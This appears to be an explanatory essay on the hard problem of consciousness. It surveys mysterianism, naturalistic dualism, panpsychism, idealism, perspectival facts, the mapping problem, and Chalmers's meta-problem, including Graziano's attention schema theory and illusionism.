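Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that experience has a natural explanation that humans will never understand. We can observe experience only through introspection and the brain only through our senses. McGinn thought that when scientists go beyond what they can observe, they propose only more things of the same general kind as those they observe. Humans may therefore be unable to form the concept that would connect the brain to experience, just as rats can't form the concept of an electron.

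The failure of so many attempts to solve the problem fits McGinn's view, but it would also be expected if the problem were merely difficult. Physicists have also developed concepts, such as the curvature of space-time, that are very unlike anything people see. Patricia Churchland regards his claim as a prediction about the future of science, which nobody is in a good position to make. The comparison with rats also has a weakness, since people can ask why brain activity is accompanied by experience, while rats can't ask what an electron is.

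Chalmers thinks it is too early to give up. He proposes treating experience as a basic feature of the world, as physicists came to treat electric charge, and looking for laws that specify which physical processes come with which experiences. He calls this view naturalistic dualism and says it contradicts nothing in physics. The view doesn't explain why experience exists, but physics doesn't explain why matter exists either. The main difficulty is testing the laws. Physicists can measure charge, but Chalmers admits that nobody can directly observe another person's experience, so we would have to choose between rival laws partly on grounds such as simplicity.

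Panpsychists go further and say that even the smallest physical things have some simple form of experience. Part of the attraction comes from Bertrand Russell's point in the 1920s that physics describes what an electron does, such as repel other electrons, but not what it is in itself. If what it is in itself involves experience, then experience did not have to appear from nowhere when brains evolved. The usual objection, called the combination problem, is that nobody knows how billions of tiny experiences could add up to one person's experience of a sunset. Love considers this at least as difficult as the original problem. Philosophers disagree even about how many subjects there are in a split-brain patient, where there are only two hemispheres to combine.

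Idealists say that the physical world depends on consciousness, rather than the reverse. Koch, who with Crick had once told neuroscientists to leave the philosophy for later, now takes a version of this view seriously. Öz (2026) reports in *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* that Koch presented his doubts at a symposium in Portugal in April 2026. Öz also quotes an unpublished essay in which Koch turns to "analytic idealism", which holds that the brain filters or shapes consciousness without producing it. Koch accepts the evidence that injuries, anaesthetics and electrical stimulation can change or remove awareness. An experience on a beach several years ago, when the boundary between himself and the world seemed to dissolve, changed his mind. He writes that it "flipped my view of reality", but does not present it as scientific evidence.

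He is right not to, because a physicalist would expect some brain states to produce that feeling. Idealism also has its own hard problem, which is to explain why a universal consciousness would divide into separate people, and why a small dose of a drug is enough to make one of them unconscious. Physicalism has a good answer to the second question, though that answer doesn't explain experience.

DeBrota and List think that all these theories share a mistake. Physicalists, dualists and panpsychists disagree about what the world contains, but they all describe it from no particular point of view. DeBrota and List explore the idea that reality also includes facts that hold only from someone's perspective. Suppose List is looking at a beige computer screen. It is a fact for everybody that he is looking at it, but "I am seeing a beige screen" is a fact only from his perspective. If such facts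 exist, we have to abandon the idea that reality is one objective world in which every fact holds absolutely and all the facts fit together. That is a lot to give up, and most philosophers would say that "I" is just List's way of referring to List.

Researchers can study consciousness without choosing between these views. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, separate the hard problem from what they call the mapping problem, which is to find out which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. A physicalist, a dualist and a panpsychist could work on this together if they agree there is a mapping to discover. But they would still need theory. When Chandaria and colleagues applied their method to current large language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence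 and which theories they gave most weight.

### Why people say there is a hard problem

In 2018 Chalmers posed what he called the meta-problem of consciousness, which is to explain why people *think* there is a hard problem. When someone says that no account of neurons could capture the redness of red, their brain produces that speech, so neuroscience should be able to explain it as it explains any other behaviour. The meta-problem is therefore one of the easy problems, as Chalmers defines them.

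The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed a solution. He thinks the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, just as it keeps one of the body to help control movement. The model of attention leaves out neurons and signals, because the brain doesn't need those details to direct attention. In his view, people rely on this model when they describe their awareness, so they describe something inside them that grasps things and has no physical parts. The theory can be tested, because if Graziano is right, disrupting the model should change both how well people control their attention and what they say about being aware.

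A first step would be to find out how common the intuition is. In 2021, Rodrigo Díaz surveyed people and found little evidence that most of them think consciousness is especially hard to explain. If philosophers mainly acquire the intuition by studying philosophy, a theory like Graziano's, which appeals to something in every human brain, predicts the intuition in many people who don't have it.

In 2021 Christopher Timmermann and colleagues reported that people's beliefs about consciousness shifted away from physicalism and towards views such as panpsychism after they attended psychedelic ceremonies, and that the shift lasted at least six months. People who choose to attend such ceremonies may be unusually open to changing their minds. But if drugs can shift these beliefs, researchers can look for the brain changes responsible.

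If someone solved the meta-problem without mentioning experience, illusionists would have the detailed explanation they need. They could also argue that we have lost our reason for believing in phenomenal consciousness. A man who is sure there is a burglar downstairs should stop relying on that belief if he learns that a drug caused it, even though there might still be a burglar. Similarly, if our brains would make us believe in phenomenal consciousness whether or not it existed, our belief is no evidence that it exists.

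This argument depends on the premise that the explanation leaves out experience itself, not just the word "experience". Papineau would deny this. If pain is a brain process that helps cause people to say they are in pain, then the explanation includes the pain under another name. A solution to the meta-problem would therefore not decide between Papineau's view and Frankish's.

It would be more awkward for a dualist who thinks experience has no effects on the brain. Chalmers has long accepted that his zombie twin, a physical duplicate of him without experience, would write the same books about the hard problem for the same physical reasons. He replies that he knows he is conscious because he is directly acquainted with his own experience, not because he infers it from what he says or writes. His twin would say the same thing and be wrong. If Chalmers is right about himself, no study of their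 brains could detect this difference between them.
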